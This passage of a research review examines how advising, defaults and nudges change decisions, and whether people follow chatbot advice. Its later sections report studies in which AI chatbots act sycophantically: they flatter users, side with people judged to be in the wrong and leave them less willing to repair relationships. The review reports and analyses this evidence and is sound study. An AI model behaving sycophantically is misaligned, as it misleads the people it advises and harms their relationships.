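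In other trials, advising changed the early steps but not the final decision. Carrell and Sacerdote report early results from Phillips and Reber, who tested mentoring by web, email and text message. More students applied to college, but enrollment did not rise. Barr and Castleman cite a trial by Bettinger and Evans in which advising raised enrollment by 1 to 2 percentage points at first, mostly at two-year colleges, and by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points in the second year.

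Advising can also lower enrollment. Barrios-Fernández and colleagues describe a study in which Hyman trained teachers to deliver a college-planning curriculum. Enrollment rose among high-achieving students and fell among low-achieving ones. The average effect of advising could therefore be near zero even if it changed many students' decisions.

| Program | Contact | Outcome | Rate without the offer | Effect of the offer |
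|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle navigators | About 6 hours, plus cash and landlord recruitment | Moves to a high-opportunity neighborhood | 15.4% | 37.8 points |
| Bottom Line | 10 to 15 hours | Earns a bachelor's degree within five years | 47.1% | 7.6 points |
| Chilean group counseling | Up to 4 hours | Enrolls in higher education | About 54% | 7 points |
| New Hampshire coaching | Weekly visits, usually for three or four weeks | Enrolls in college | 43.8% | 6.0 points |
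| Virtual advising | Texts, calls and video meetings | Attends a college with a high graduation rate | About 50% | 2.7 points |
| MAAPS | Three years of monitoring and advising | Earns a degree within six years | 70% | None |

The outcomes differ too much to rank the programs strictly, but hours of contact don't explain the differences between them. Four hours of contact in Chile had about as large an effect on enrollment as weekly visits in New Hampshire, while three years of MAAPS had no measurable effect.

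### Information without the help

Researchers often say that information alone does little to change decisions like these. Three of the trials tested this by giving some people information without an advisor. In New Hampshire, one group received letters, emails and phone calls from colleges encouraging them to apply. Their enrollment rate was half a percentage point lower than the comparison group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Chile, an information package slightly improved students' knowledge of financial aid but didn't change enrollment.

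In a second Seattle trial, Bergman and colleagues gave some families information about neighborhoods and money toward a move, but no navigator. This raised the share who moved to high-opportunity neighborhoods by 8.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A reduced version of the full program, with limited help from a navigator, raised it by 13.8 points, and the full program raised it by 40.8. The full program cost about three times as much as the reduced version and had about three times the effect, so within a single program, more help had a larger effect.

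The Chilean comparison looks the cleanest because the counseling sessions covered the same information as the package, but many students may never have read the package. Among those who answered a survey at the end of the year, only 20.5% in the information-only schools reported receiving the personalized letter it contained, compared with 67.1% of the students assigned to counseling. The New Hampshire test has a similar weakness, since only 14% of students agreed to take part. Its results also don't rule out a gain of up to 3.2 points. These trials show that sending people information does little, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when people take it in.

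One exception is a 2013 study by Hoxby and Turner, cited by Carrell and Sacerdote, in which high-achieving students who received a tailored packet and application fee waivers were 5 percentage points more likely to attend a college that matched their ability. However, a later national mailing of brochures about selective colleges had no effect on where students enrolled, according to Gurantz and colleagues, some of whom also ran the mailing study. A more durable exception is the University of Michigan, where applications and enrollment rose substantially when talented low-income students learned in advance what aid they would get if admitted. Information seems most likely to change a decision when it resolves a specific uncertainty that was holding the person back.

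Castleman says in *Navigating the college choice process* (2025), a summary published by the American Economic Association, that "human-centric approaches" may have much larger effects than "AI-first interventions". He may be right, but his own trial doesn't test this, because its students left high school in 2015 and 2016 and nobody in it used a chatbot. The failed alternatives in this literature are mostly letters, brochures and automated messages. A chatbot is somewhere between a brochure and an advisor, because it can answer follow-up questions and work through a form with a student.

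### What the stronger programs have in common

The effects were largest for people who had not yet decided and had nobody else to help them. In New Hampshire, coaching had no effect on students whose parents helped with their applications, but raised enrollment by 11.8 points among the rest. The data on parental help came from a survey that only about a quarter of students answered, after the program. In Chile, students whose parents had less education or lower expectations gained 11 to 12 points, and more advantaged students gained 3 to 6. MAAPS and the virtual program worked with people who had mostly made the choice being measured. Students in MAAPS were already at university, and nearly all the high achievers in the virtual program were going to college with or without an advisor.

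Some of the advice replaced advice students would have gotten elsewhere. According to the online appendix to Barr and Castleman's *Increasing Degree Attainment Among Low-Income Students*, students with a Bottom Line advisor were about 9 percentage points less likely to talk to their school counselor about how to apply to college, and about 9 points less likely to talk to a parent about how to apply for aid. Most of the other differences were too small to distinguish from chance. In Chile, counseled students relied less on relatives and more on official sources. The trials measure the net effect of advising after this replacement, which is what we need to estimate how many decisions changed.

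Most of the successful programs help with forms and deadlines, but that probably isn't enough to explain their success. In the Bottom Line trial, nearly all the students applied to college and for financial aid whether or not they had an advisor, but those with an advisor sent nearly three more applications and were more likely to go through their aid offers with someone (84% compared with 67%). Carrell and Sacerdote found no evidence that coaching was particularly helpful to disorganized students. Coaching also didn't work by correcting mistaken beliefs about cost. Students guessed that a year at an in-state public four-year college cost $25,000, when tuition and fees were between about $12,500 and $16,400, but the size of their error made little difference to how much coaching helped.

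Carrell and Sacerdote concluded that their coaches substituted for the time and encouragement of a parent or teacher. Interviews in Seattle also suggest that encouragement matters. Families there had often searched before without success and had come to think they couldn't move to a better neighborhood, until a navigator made it seem possible. In Chile, counseling made students more confident in what they knew about financial aid, but the information package did not.

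The evidence that trust matters is weaker than the evidence that the programs work. People who receive a lot of help naturally speak well of the helper, and none of these trials varied trust while holding the amount of help fixed. The evidence for repeated contact is better, because the reduced program in Seattle had a much smaller effect than the full one, but the reduced program also offered less practical help. It matters for chatbots which kind of help produced the results, because they can explain and encourage at any hour but can't persuade a reluctant landlord to accept a tenant.

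### Similar advisors with a large effect

Although counselors in Massachusetts differed in effectiveness, results from Bottom Line suggest that a good program doesn't depend on finding unusually good people. Mulhern cites it as a program whose counselors differed little in effectiveness. Students there ended up with advisors almost at random, and *Exploring Variation in College Counselor Effectiveness* (Barr and Castleman, 2019) found that advisors' characteristics and behavior had little relationship with how their students did. The later data on degrees show the same pattern. Barr and Castleman credit the organization's recruitment, training and curriculum rather than a few star advisors.

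The trial was too small to show whether the advisors were equally good. It assigned 1,687 students to about 30 advisors, or roughly 56 each. With so few students per advisor, luck alone would make the share earning a degree vary between advisors by a standard deviation of 6 to 7 points. A real spread of 2 points, like the one among Massachusetts counselors, would be almost impossible to detect. Even if the spread at Bottom Line was that large, the program's effect on four-year enrollment was more than four times its size, so getting an advisor mattered much more than getting a better one.

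The same could be true of chatbots, which may differ from one another even less. The Bottom Line trial shows that standardized advice can have a large effect when people deliver it. But the students also had a person expecting them at the next meeting, and the trial can't separate the effect of that from the effect of the advice.

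## How much defaults and small prompts change enrollment

Unlike advising programs, defaults change decisions without relying on a person who takes an interest in the outcome. A school district that signs parents up for a service unless they object may enroll nearly all of them without persuading anyone.

A recommendation names the option somebody thinks is best, but unlike a default, it has no effect until the person acts on it. A reminder prompts someone to do a task they already knew about, such as filing an aid form before Friday. A simplification reduces the work involved, for example by replacing a long form with a single box to tick. Researchers call all of these, along with defaults, nudges, because they leave people's options and costs almost unchanged. This grouping has caused confusion, because a new default can change enrollment by tens of percentage points while a reminder may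 not change it at all.

### Automatic enrollment in pensions

The best-known evidence comes from a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its 401(k) retirement savings plan unless they opted out. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) found that 86% of employees hired under the new rule participated, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, when they had worked there for a similar length of time. Most of the new participants also kept the default contribution of 3% of pay and the default fund, a combination that hardly anyone had chosen before. So the default raised saving among people who would have saved nothing, but lowered it for some who would have picked a higher rate.

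Part of the 37-point gap arose because the default got people into the plan sooner, though many of them would have joined eventually. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that among workers hired before automatic enrollment, about 25% participated after one month of service, 55% after two months and 80% after 20 months.

In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) compared the savings of 62,430 employees hired in the year after nine companies introduced automatic savings policies with those of 55,937 hired in the year before. Each company introduced automatic enrollment, auto-escalation (which raises an employee's contribution on a schedule unless the employee refuses), or both. Earlier methods, which extrapolate from first-year contributions and assume that 85% of employees accept escalation, put the average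 increase in saving at 2.6% of income. Choi and colleagues estimate 0.6%. For someone earning $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

The effect shrank for several reasons. Employees who had to sign up themselves raised their contributions faster and partly caught up. In a wider sample of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first scheduled increase, and 29% accepted the third. Many employees left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions. Those who left also withdrew 42% of the money as cash instead of keeping it in a retirement account.

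The sample is small, at nine companies, and the calculation assumes that people who change jobs join a company with the same plan and behave the same way again. Escalation is also more popular elsewhere, and about 60% of employees accept it at Vanguard, a large plan administrator. But when Choi and colleagues substituted Vanguard's rates, the effect at the companies with escalation rose by only 0.4% of income.

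The default greatly increased participation, but employees then made many other choices that it didn't control. The new estimate doesn't disprove that increase, though skeptics saw the result as a blow to the whole field. An email quoted in *The Edlin factor strikes again* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, calls automatic saving the "crown jewel" of research on nudges.

### Why people stay with a default

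Economists and psychologists have proposed three main explanations for why defaults change enrollment. Switching takes effort, so people put it off. People may also take the default as a sign of what the employer or school recommends. Or they may judge the alternatives against the default, so that giving it up feels like a loss. The last two explanations can also apply to a chatbot's suggestion, even when accepting it takes as much work as rejecting it.

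There is strong evidence that effort and delay reduce enrollment. *Simplification and Defaults Affect Adoption and Impact of Technology* (Bergman, Lasky-Fink and Rogers, 2020) tested three ways of enrolling parents in a service that sends weekly alerts about their children's progress at school. The standard sign-up process enrolled 1% of parents, a simplified one enrolled 11%, and automatic enrollment reached 95%. Most of the 84-point gap between the last two probably comes from parents who never read the message or never got around to answering it, though some parents may have read automatic enrollment as an endorsement.

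Only automatic enrollment improved students' average grades, by 0.06 grade points. The alerts may have helped just as much in families that signed up themselves, but at 1% take-up that would have raised the average by less than 0.001 points, too little for a trial of this size to detect. District leaders overestimated take-up under the standard process by about 40 percentage points, so they could easily conclude that a useful service doesn't work when hardly anyone has received it.

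Simplifying enrollment can raise pension participation even when the default stays the same. In *Simplification and Saving*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2013) studied employees who could join a plan in one step, with a preselected contribution rate and investments. Employees who did nothing still stayed out. Enrollment rose by 10 to 20 percentage points, or between a quarter and a half of the gap that Madrian and Shea found at a different employer. The reduced effort may not explain the whole increase, because employees may have taken the preselected package as advice.

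The clearest evidence that people treat defaults as endorsements comes from a change to the ACT, a college admission test. Before the fall of 1997, students who took the ACT could send their scores to three colleges for free, and each further report cost $6. Then the ACT made the fourth report free. Pallais (2013), in *Small Differences that Matter*, found that the share of students sending exactly four reports rose from 3% to 74% between the high school classes of 1996 and 2000, while the share sending exactly three fell from 82% to 10%. Students who took the rival SAT, which had always offered four free reports, barely changed their behavior.

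Effort can't explain this jump, because the registration form had six lines for colleges before and after the change, and students had to write each name either way. Pallais suggests that students took the number of free reports as the number they ought to send. Her explanation is plausible but not proven, because a strong dislike of paying anything would produce the same pattern.

*Student Loan Nudges* (Marx and Turner, 2018) comes closest to isolating the effect of the reference point. At a large community college, Marx and Turner randomly varied the federal loan listed in students' financial aid letters. Some letters listed $0, while others listed $3,500 or $4,500, depending on the student's progress toward a degree. The letters did not affect how much students could borrow. The college emailed both groups instructions for getting a loan, and anyone who did nothing got no loan. Among students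 assigned to the $0 letter, 23% borrowed. A letter listing a loan raised borrowing by 9 percentage points among those who received it.

Since the default was the same for everyone, inertia can't explain the difference. A reference point can explain only part of it, because only about 2 of the 9 points came from students who borrowed exactly the amount listed. Marx and Turner attribute more than three-quarters of the effect to students learning from the letter that they could get a loan, even though they had also received this information by email. A similar experiment at a second college had no clear effect, but it was much smaller, and students there had to complete more paperwork to borrow.

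The results for the parents' alerts conflict with a meta-analysis of 58 default studies. In it, Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) found larger effects where people were likely to see the default as a recommendation or as something they already had, but not where it mainly saved effort. Those studies differ in many other ways, though, so the experiments that change one feature at a time are better evidence. All three mechanisms probably play a role, with effort mattering most when people aren't paying attention and the implied recommendation mattering most when they are.

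### From the first step to enrollment

A default usually controls one step of a longer process, and much of its effect can disappear by the next step. In the ACT case, low-income students sent about 0.8 more reports each, but only about 0.1 more applications. Most of the extra reports went to colleges where the students never applied.

Even so, Pallais found that low-income students attended more selective colleges, where average ACT scores were about 0.24 points higher on the test's 36-point scale. That seems large, because each extra application would have to raise the average score at the student's college by nearly 2 points to account for the whole gain. The estimates that use SAT-takers as a comparison group are also less stable. The policy probably changed where some students went, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

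Automatic enrollment in advanced courses has changed which courses students take. At least seven states have introduced such policies, according to Education Commission of the States' *Expanding Advanced Course Auto-Enrollment in Texas and Washington*. In 2019, Dallas began placing fifth graders with good math scores in an advanced track for sixth grade unless their families objected. *Closing the Gaps*, by Vargas Castaño, Antoine and Miller, compares Dallas with a weighted combination of three similar Texas districts and estimates that the policy raised the share of students taking Algebra I before high school by 13 percentage points, from 23.6%. The increase was 16.4 points for Hispanic students and 5.8 points for Black students, whose gain was smaller partly because fewer of them scored above the cutoff.

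Li and Streich's *Leveling Up* studied more than 70 Washington state districts that adopted automatic enrollment in advanced high school courses. More students took advanced courses, and grades and graduation rates held steady. But *Examining Effects of Advanced Course Automatic Enrollment Policies and Automatic Notification Tools*, from the research organization AIR, reports no significant effect on whether students enrolled in college or stayed for a second year. AIR suggests that a change in 11th or 12th grade comes too late to alter students' plans.

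AIR also tested a tool, in a trial in 110 schools, that told ninth graders, their families and their counselors that the student was ready for advanced courses but left the choice to them. The tool had no overall effect on the courses students took in 10th grade, but it raised the share who planned to take an advanced course in 11th grade by 22 to 24 percentage points. Plans like these are weak evidence of steering until someone checks whether the students followed through.

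Some colleges have tried direct admission, in which they offer students a place before they apply. *Experimental Evidence on "Direct Admissions" from Four States* (Odle and Delaney, 2025) reports the largest trial, which involved nearly 32,000 students and six universities. In January 2022, half the students received a guaranteed place, a fee waiver and a shorter application with no essay. They still had to submit the application to claim the place, so enrollment was not automatic.

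The offer raised the share of students who applied to any college after that date by 2.7 percentage points, from 23%. It raised the share who applied to the college making the offer by 2.8 points, from 1.7%. Enrollment did not change, and the results rule out an increase of more than about 1 point. Odle and Delaney think cost remained the main obstacle. Their earlier study of Idaho, which offered places to all its high school graduates, estimated that first-time enrollment rose by 4% to 8% at the state's colleges, with little or no gain among low-income students. That estimate is less reliable because Idaho did not assign offers by lottery.

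Direct admission has since grown quickly. Common App (2026), which runs the main shared application for American colleges, reports that more than 800,000 students received offers in 2025–2026 and that, after receiving an offer, 25% of students applied to at least one college they weren't already considering. The trial's 2.8 points is a much better guide to how many applications an offer causes, because the 25% figure has no comparison group and students often add colleges during the winter anyway.

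Some small changes do affect later outcomes. In the loan experiment, each additional borrower earned 3.7 more course credits and was 11 percentage points more likely to transfer to a public four-year college the following year. The published version, Marx and Turner (2019), kept the transfer estimate. Research for Action's *Admissions Redesigns* (2026) describes an application program with fee waivers that raised applications from 55% to 67% and enrollment from 29% to 34%. The students in the loan experiment were already in college, and the prompt led them to money they could use immediately, without another year of forms.

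### Filling in the form and sending a reminder

American students need to file a long federal form, the FAFSA, to get most financial aid. Research for Action cites an experiment by Bettinger and colleagues (2012) that offered low-income families help with the form at H&R Block, a tax preparation company. Software copied answers from the family's tax return, and a tax preparer asked the remaining questions, usually in under ten minutes, and offered to file the form. Among high school seniors whose parents got this help, 36% completed two years of college within the next three years, compared with 28% in the comparison group. Another group received an estimate of their aid and advice to apply, but no help with the form, and did no better than the comparison group.

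Text messages and emails are much cheaper, and they worked in early trials in single districts and colleges, but not in larger trials. *Digital Messaging to Improve College Enrollment and Success* (Avery, Castleman and colleagues, 2020) summarizes two experiments by Bird and colleagues that encouraged students to apply for aid. One reached 450,000 low-income or first-generation students, and the other several hundred thousand students in one large state. Neither had a measurable effect on enrollment, staying in college or receiving aid, and the samples were large enough to rule out all but tiny effects.

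Avery and colleagues' own national trial, which covered about 70,000 students at 745 high schools, added human advisors. Students in half the schools received a text about once a month from an advisor who would answer their replies. Immediate college enrollment was just over 1 percentage point lower in this group, from a base of 61%. The advisors may have caused some of this difference by telling students with serious money worries to wait until they had an affordable plan, which might have been good advice.

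The comparison students also received texts, every two months and with automated replies, so the trial tested the value of the advisors more than that of texting. Among students with advisors, 65% replied at least once, but only about 3% had long exchanges with them. Each advisor was responsible for several thousand students.

A second trial in 72 Texas schools had better results. The texts came from the students' own counselors, arrived every week or two and sometimes reflected a student's progress on a form. Aid applications rose by 8 to 9 percentage points, and the share of students applying to an in-state public college rose by 8 points. Enrollment rose by about 2 points, which could be due to chance. Avery and colleagues credit the students' relationship with the counselor, but the Texas schools also started from lower rates and sent twice as many messages. The two trials can't show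 which of these differences mattered.

### The dispute over average effects

The debate over how much a typical nudge changes behavior is now about publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results and leave out dull ones. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 SDs, which is large for such inexpensive interventions. Changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, had bigger effects than information or reminders.

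Mertens and colleagues found signs of publication bias but kept their main estimate. Maier and colleagues (2022) replied with *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, which reanalyzed the same data using a model of which results go unpublished. Their corrected average was 0.04 SDs, with an uncertainty range that included zero. They found evidence against an average effect for information and reminders, but the data on changing how choices are structured were inconclusive. Effects also varied a lot, so some nudges may work well even though the average is near zero.

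DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of the problem by obtaining every trial from two American organizations that run nudges for government agencies. Across these 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people who took the intended action by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average in trials published in academic journals was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication of small studies, and most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudges tested.

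For a letter, email or text message, 1.4 points is the most believable starting estimate, though the messaging campaigns suggest that even this is too high for college enrollment. The estimate doesn't apply to defaults, because the government trials hardly ever changed one, and an effect as large as the one on parents' sign-ups is clear without a model of missing studies. It is harder to determine how much of a default's effect remains years later.

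### Which AI behavior resembles which case

None of these experiments involved a chatbot, so they apply to AI only by analogy. How well the analogy holds depends on what the AI system does. When a student asks which degree to choose, it might name nursing first, draft an application to a nursing program, or submit the application unless she tells it not to.

When a chatbot names nursing first to someone choosing a degree, the suggestion resembles the aid letter that listed a loan. She still has to do all the work of applying, so inertia doesn't favor nursing over any other degree. Most students who responded to the letter seem to have learned of an option they had overlooked. If the same is true of chatbots, the first suggestion will matter most when she hasn't thought of nursing, and much less when she already has a shortlist. A chatbot also gives reasons and answers a question she chose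 to ask, which makes its endorsement more explicit than a number in a letter. The South Korean employees who saw an AI recommendation had already picked a pension portfolio, which gave them a reference point. Someone who asks before choosing has no such reference point and may be swayed more.

The H&R Block experiment is the closest match to an AI advisor drafting someone's application. It suggests that several more people in every hundred may enroll if paperwork is the main obstacle. Drafting will add little to total enrollment among people who would complete the forms anyway, as nearly all the students in the Bottom Line trial did, but it could still change which option they choose. If the nursing application is ready to send and the teaching application would take another hour, nursing has some of the advantages of a default.

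Submitting a student's application unless she objects is a true default and could have the largest effect. But she must first opt in by giving the AI system permission to act for her, so the 1% and 11% sign-up rates for parents' alerts may be as relevant as the 95%. Direct admission also shows that making one step easy achieves little when cost or later paperwork stops people. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, could remove more of those obstacles by filing the aid form, accepting the place and applying for housing. No pension plan or college in these studies set defaults for so many steps in a row, so their results may underestimate the effect of such an agent.

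The agent may also pass on defaults that other people set. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave AI agents choices with defaults, suggestions and highlighted information. The agents responded to these nudges much more strongly than people do. A college or lender that preselects an option on its website might therefore influence an agent more than it would influence the student.

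Nobody seems to have published a trial in which an agent makes a consequential personal decision for people unless they object. Such a trial could randomly assign users of the same agent to a version that asks before submitting an application or one that submits it unless they object. Given the pension results, the trial would need to count how many people were still enrolled two years later, not just how many applications were submitted.

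## Whether people act on personal advice from AI

In July 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran the trial mentioned earlier to find out how often people carry out a chatbot's advice on matters such as jobs and relationships. The results suggest that people take such advice seriously, but can't show how many would have acted differently without it.

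### The UK trial

Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions that helped them settle on a specific problem. They then had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, at the time one of the most widely used AI models.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions. Eight covered every combination of three choices about the chatbot's instructions: whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for specific, actionable advice, and whether they included personal details such as the participant's demographics, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem. In the ninth, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest instead. A second AI model screened every message, and GPT-4o replaced any flagged as potentially harmful.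 The researchers checked the flagged messages by hand and judged that 0.09% of all messages might have contained harmful advice.

About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. In the eight advice conditions, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby condition. Only one of the three changes to the instructions, giving the chatbot personal details, made a reliable difference. With those details, 77.7% of people said they followed its advice, compared with 73.6% without them.

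To test whether people are warier of advice when more is at stake, the researchers had an AI model grade the main piece of advice in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. They found no reliable relationship between these stakes and whether people followed the advice. Even in the higher-stakes categories, more than 60% of people said they had done what the chatbot advised. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people don't adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences, but the evidence for this is fairly weak, because their best estimate was that people followed high-stakes advice somewhat less and the range of uncertainty only just included no difference. Most of the problems people raised were also relatively minor, so few conversations can have been about something like a divorce.

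People were most likely to follow advice about problems of medium severity and least likely, at 62%, to follow advice about the most severe ones. They were also less likely to follow advice about careers (64.8%) than about health (73.0%), though this breakdown by topic seems to cover a wider group than the 75.6% figure. The difference may be because it is easier to go to bed earlier than to change jobs within three weeks.

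People who discussed a problem with a chatbot felt slightly worse right afterwards than people who discussed a hobby, but by the follow-up the two groups no longer differed in well-being. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was also true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who were already ready to change something were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Since every participant talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether AI advice is better or worse for well-being than no conversation.

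### Why the 16-point gap does not measure steering

These results resemble the invented retraining example, but in that example both groups faced the same choice. In the UK trial, the 59.5% reported following advice about hobbies. The researchers had instructed the control chatbot only to stay on the subject, but it still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. The 16-point gap is therefore the difference between how often people say they follow advice about a problem and how often they say they follow advice about a hobby.

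Nobody observed what participants would have done about their problems without advice, and the hobby group can't be used to estimate it. So the real effect could be smaller or larger than 16 points.

The amount of advice may also explain part of the gap. Conversations about problems contained far more suggestions than those about hobbies, so people had more chances to follow at least one.

The trial also relied on participants' own reports, which nobody checked. If the chatbot advised someone to exercise, sleep more and see a doctor, that person could reasonably claim to have followed its advice after only taking up running. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered what they did or given answers that made them look good.

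Some evidence suggests that people misjudge how they use AI. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, asked 52 regular users to rank the ways they used chatbots for personal questions, and compared the answers with their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most common use. As a group, they ranked asking the AI to make a decision fourth, but it ranked first in their chat histories. People might remember what they did about a problem better than they remember how they use chatbots, but they could still misjudge how much a chatbot influenced what they did.

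One result from the UK trial is weak evidence that the advice steered people. Participants were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, and surprising advice is less likely to match what they already planned to do. However, the researchers didn't control how surprising the advice was, so the people who got surprising advice may have differed from the rest in other ways.

A better trial would ask everyone what they planned to do about their problem, randomly assign them to discuss it with a chatbot either right away or after a month's wait, and then compare what the two groups did during that month. A few trials of college chatbots have used enrollment records, which avoids relying on self-report. For smaller decisions, researchers have recently run something close to the trial described above.

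### Advice that moves people away from their first leaning

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30 that economists often study. For example, participants decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide money between savings and a stock fund, or how much tax someone owed. They first said which way they were leaning. Then, at random, they either made their final choice immediately or chatted with an AI model for up to four minutes before choosing.

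Among people who had no chat, those who leaned toward a higher number (such as sending more money) ended up choosing 1.03 SDs more, on average, than those who leaned toward a lower one. Conlon and Schwardmann measured how the chat changed this gap:

change in the gap = effect on people leaning up − effect on people leaning down

The chat lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.113 SDs and raised the choices of people leaning down by 0.103 SDs. This narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.216 SDs. Because the two shifts nearly cancel out, a study that compared only average choices with and without AI would have found almost no effect.

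The result is surprising because the model was sycophantic, tending to agree with users and flatter them. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised were on the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chats to push people further in the direction they already leaned.

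Conlon and Schwardmann explain this by arguing that the model's replies also included points people hadn't considered. Someone who leans toward an option has probably already thought of the main reasons for it, so hearing them again makes little difference, while a single new objection may matter a lot. In support of this, after a chat, participants made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller on tasks with a correct answer, and they became more confident in their choices on all kinds of tasks.

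To test whether sycophancy had any effect, they also told the model to help some participants feel confident about their leaning. In those chats, 77% of its arguments supported the user, and the gap between the two groups was about the same as with no chat. The extra sycophancy canceled out the effect of the information but didn't make choices more extreme than if people had decided alone.

The 0.216 SD estimate is probably a bit too high, because three of the 30 tasks offered only two options, and random switching on those tasks would also pull the groups together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with a measure of how sure people were, the effect fell to 0.134 SDs. Random switching can't explain the whole result, though, since it would not have made people more accurate.

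This is much better evidence of steering than the UK trial, because the researchers recorded real choices and had a comparison group that got no advice. But most of the decisions were small, and participants had formed their leanings minutes earlier, about problems they had never seen. Someone who has spent a year thinking about leaving a partner has probably already heard most of the objections, and may be much harder to persuade.

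### Sycophancy in personal conflicts

Sycophancy had more worrying effects when people asked about their relationships. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a conflict. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

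They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale, a 25% increase. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, a 10% decrease. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined being in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference.

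These findings seem to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's, but the two teams made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues found that people became surer of themselves with a sycophantic chatbot than with a more critical one. They had no group without AI, so they couldn't tell whether people would have been less sure with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann found the same pattern between their more and less sycophantic models, with a difference of about 0.18 SDs. Both teams therefore found that more sycophancy keeps people closer to where they started. They could still disagree about whether an ordinary chatbot is better than none, but only Conlon and Schwardmann tested that.

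The kind of problem probably matters too. A chatbot can have better information about tax rules than the user, so it can correct a mistake even while flattering them. In a conflict, it has only the user's side of the story, and the user may most need to see the other person's. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report, in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. The same chatbot might therefore improve someone's choice of pension and worsen their decision about a marriage, though neither team studied decisions that large. In the earlier version, the researchers explain that they chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid upsetting participants.

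Neither study compared a chatbot with the friend or relative someone might have asked instead. Cheng and colleagues took their human advice from professional columnists and Reddit users whose comments were popular, and both groups are probably more willing than a friend to tell someone they are wrong. If a person's friends would have taken their side anyway, a sycophantic chatbot may change little.

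People seem to like some agreement. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its replies more highly and were more willing to use it again. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This may be because people want about as much agreement as current chatbots already give them. In the UK trial, Luettgau and colleagues found no reliable link between how sycophantic a conversation was overall and whether people followed the advice. In a later exploratory analysis, however, people were more likely to follow a chatbot that flattered them.

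### Coming back for more advice

Studies of a single conversation may understate the influence of a chatbot that someone consults every day and that keeps a record of what they said. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied 992 people who talked to an AI model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers set the topics, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. One group used a model with no information about them, another used a model given summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third used a model given a profile based on a long survey.

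After each session, participants rated how willing they were to accept the advice and act on it. This willingness rose slightly in every group, by about 0.08 SDs per session. But personalization reduced it at first. After the first session, it was 0.35 SDs lower in the memory group and 0.41 SDs lower in the survey group than among people using the ordinary model. By the fifth day, the survey group's gap had shrunk by about half.

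This seems to contradict the UK trial, in which personal details raised the share of people who reported following the advice by 4 points. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people find it intrusive when a chatbot they have just started using seems to know them. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the first session the memory group's model had no memories to use, only instructions on how to personalize its replies. The researchers acknowledge that these instructions may have caused the difference. Their study also measured willingness to act right after a conversation, while the UK trial measured reported actions weeks later. Neither study provides much support for the idea that personal information makes a chatbot's advice far more influential, though five days of memory is little compared with the months or years that a chatbot may now store.

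Repeated use may have a larger effect on whom people ask. By the end of the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Participants in the memory group and the group with the ordinary model had become less comfortable asking people, but those in the survey group had not. Since everyone in the study used a chatbot, it's hard to be sure that the chatbot caused the change.

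*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total. One of them, which lasted three weeks, found a similar pattern. People who used a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family, and they grew less satisfied with their real-life interactions. If these changes last, chatbots may influence people more, because friends will have fewer chances to object to a bad plan.

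### Asking for a verdict

How much a chatbot influences a decision probably also depends on what people ask it. Asking "What should I do?" hands over more of the choice than asking "What are my options?" *LLMs as Oracles* calls the first kind of request "oracle" use, which includes asking an AI to interpret a situation, judge who is right, make a decision or write a personal message from scratch.

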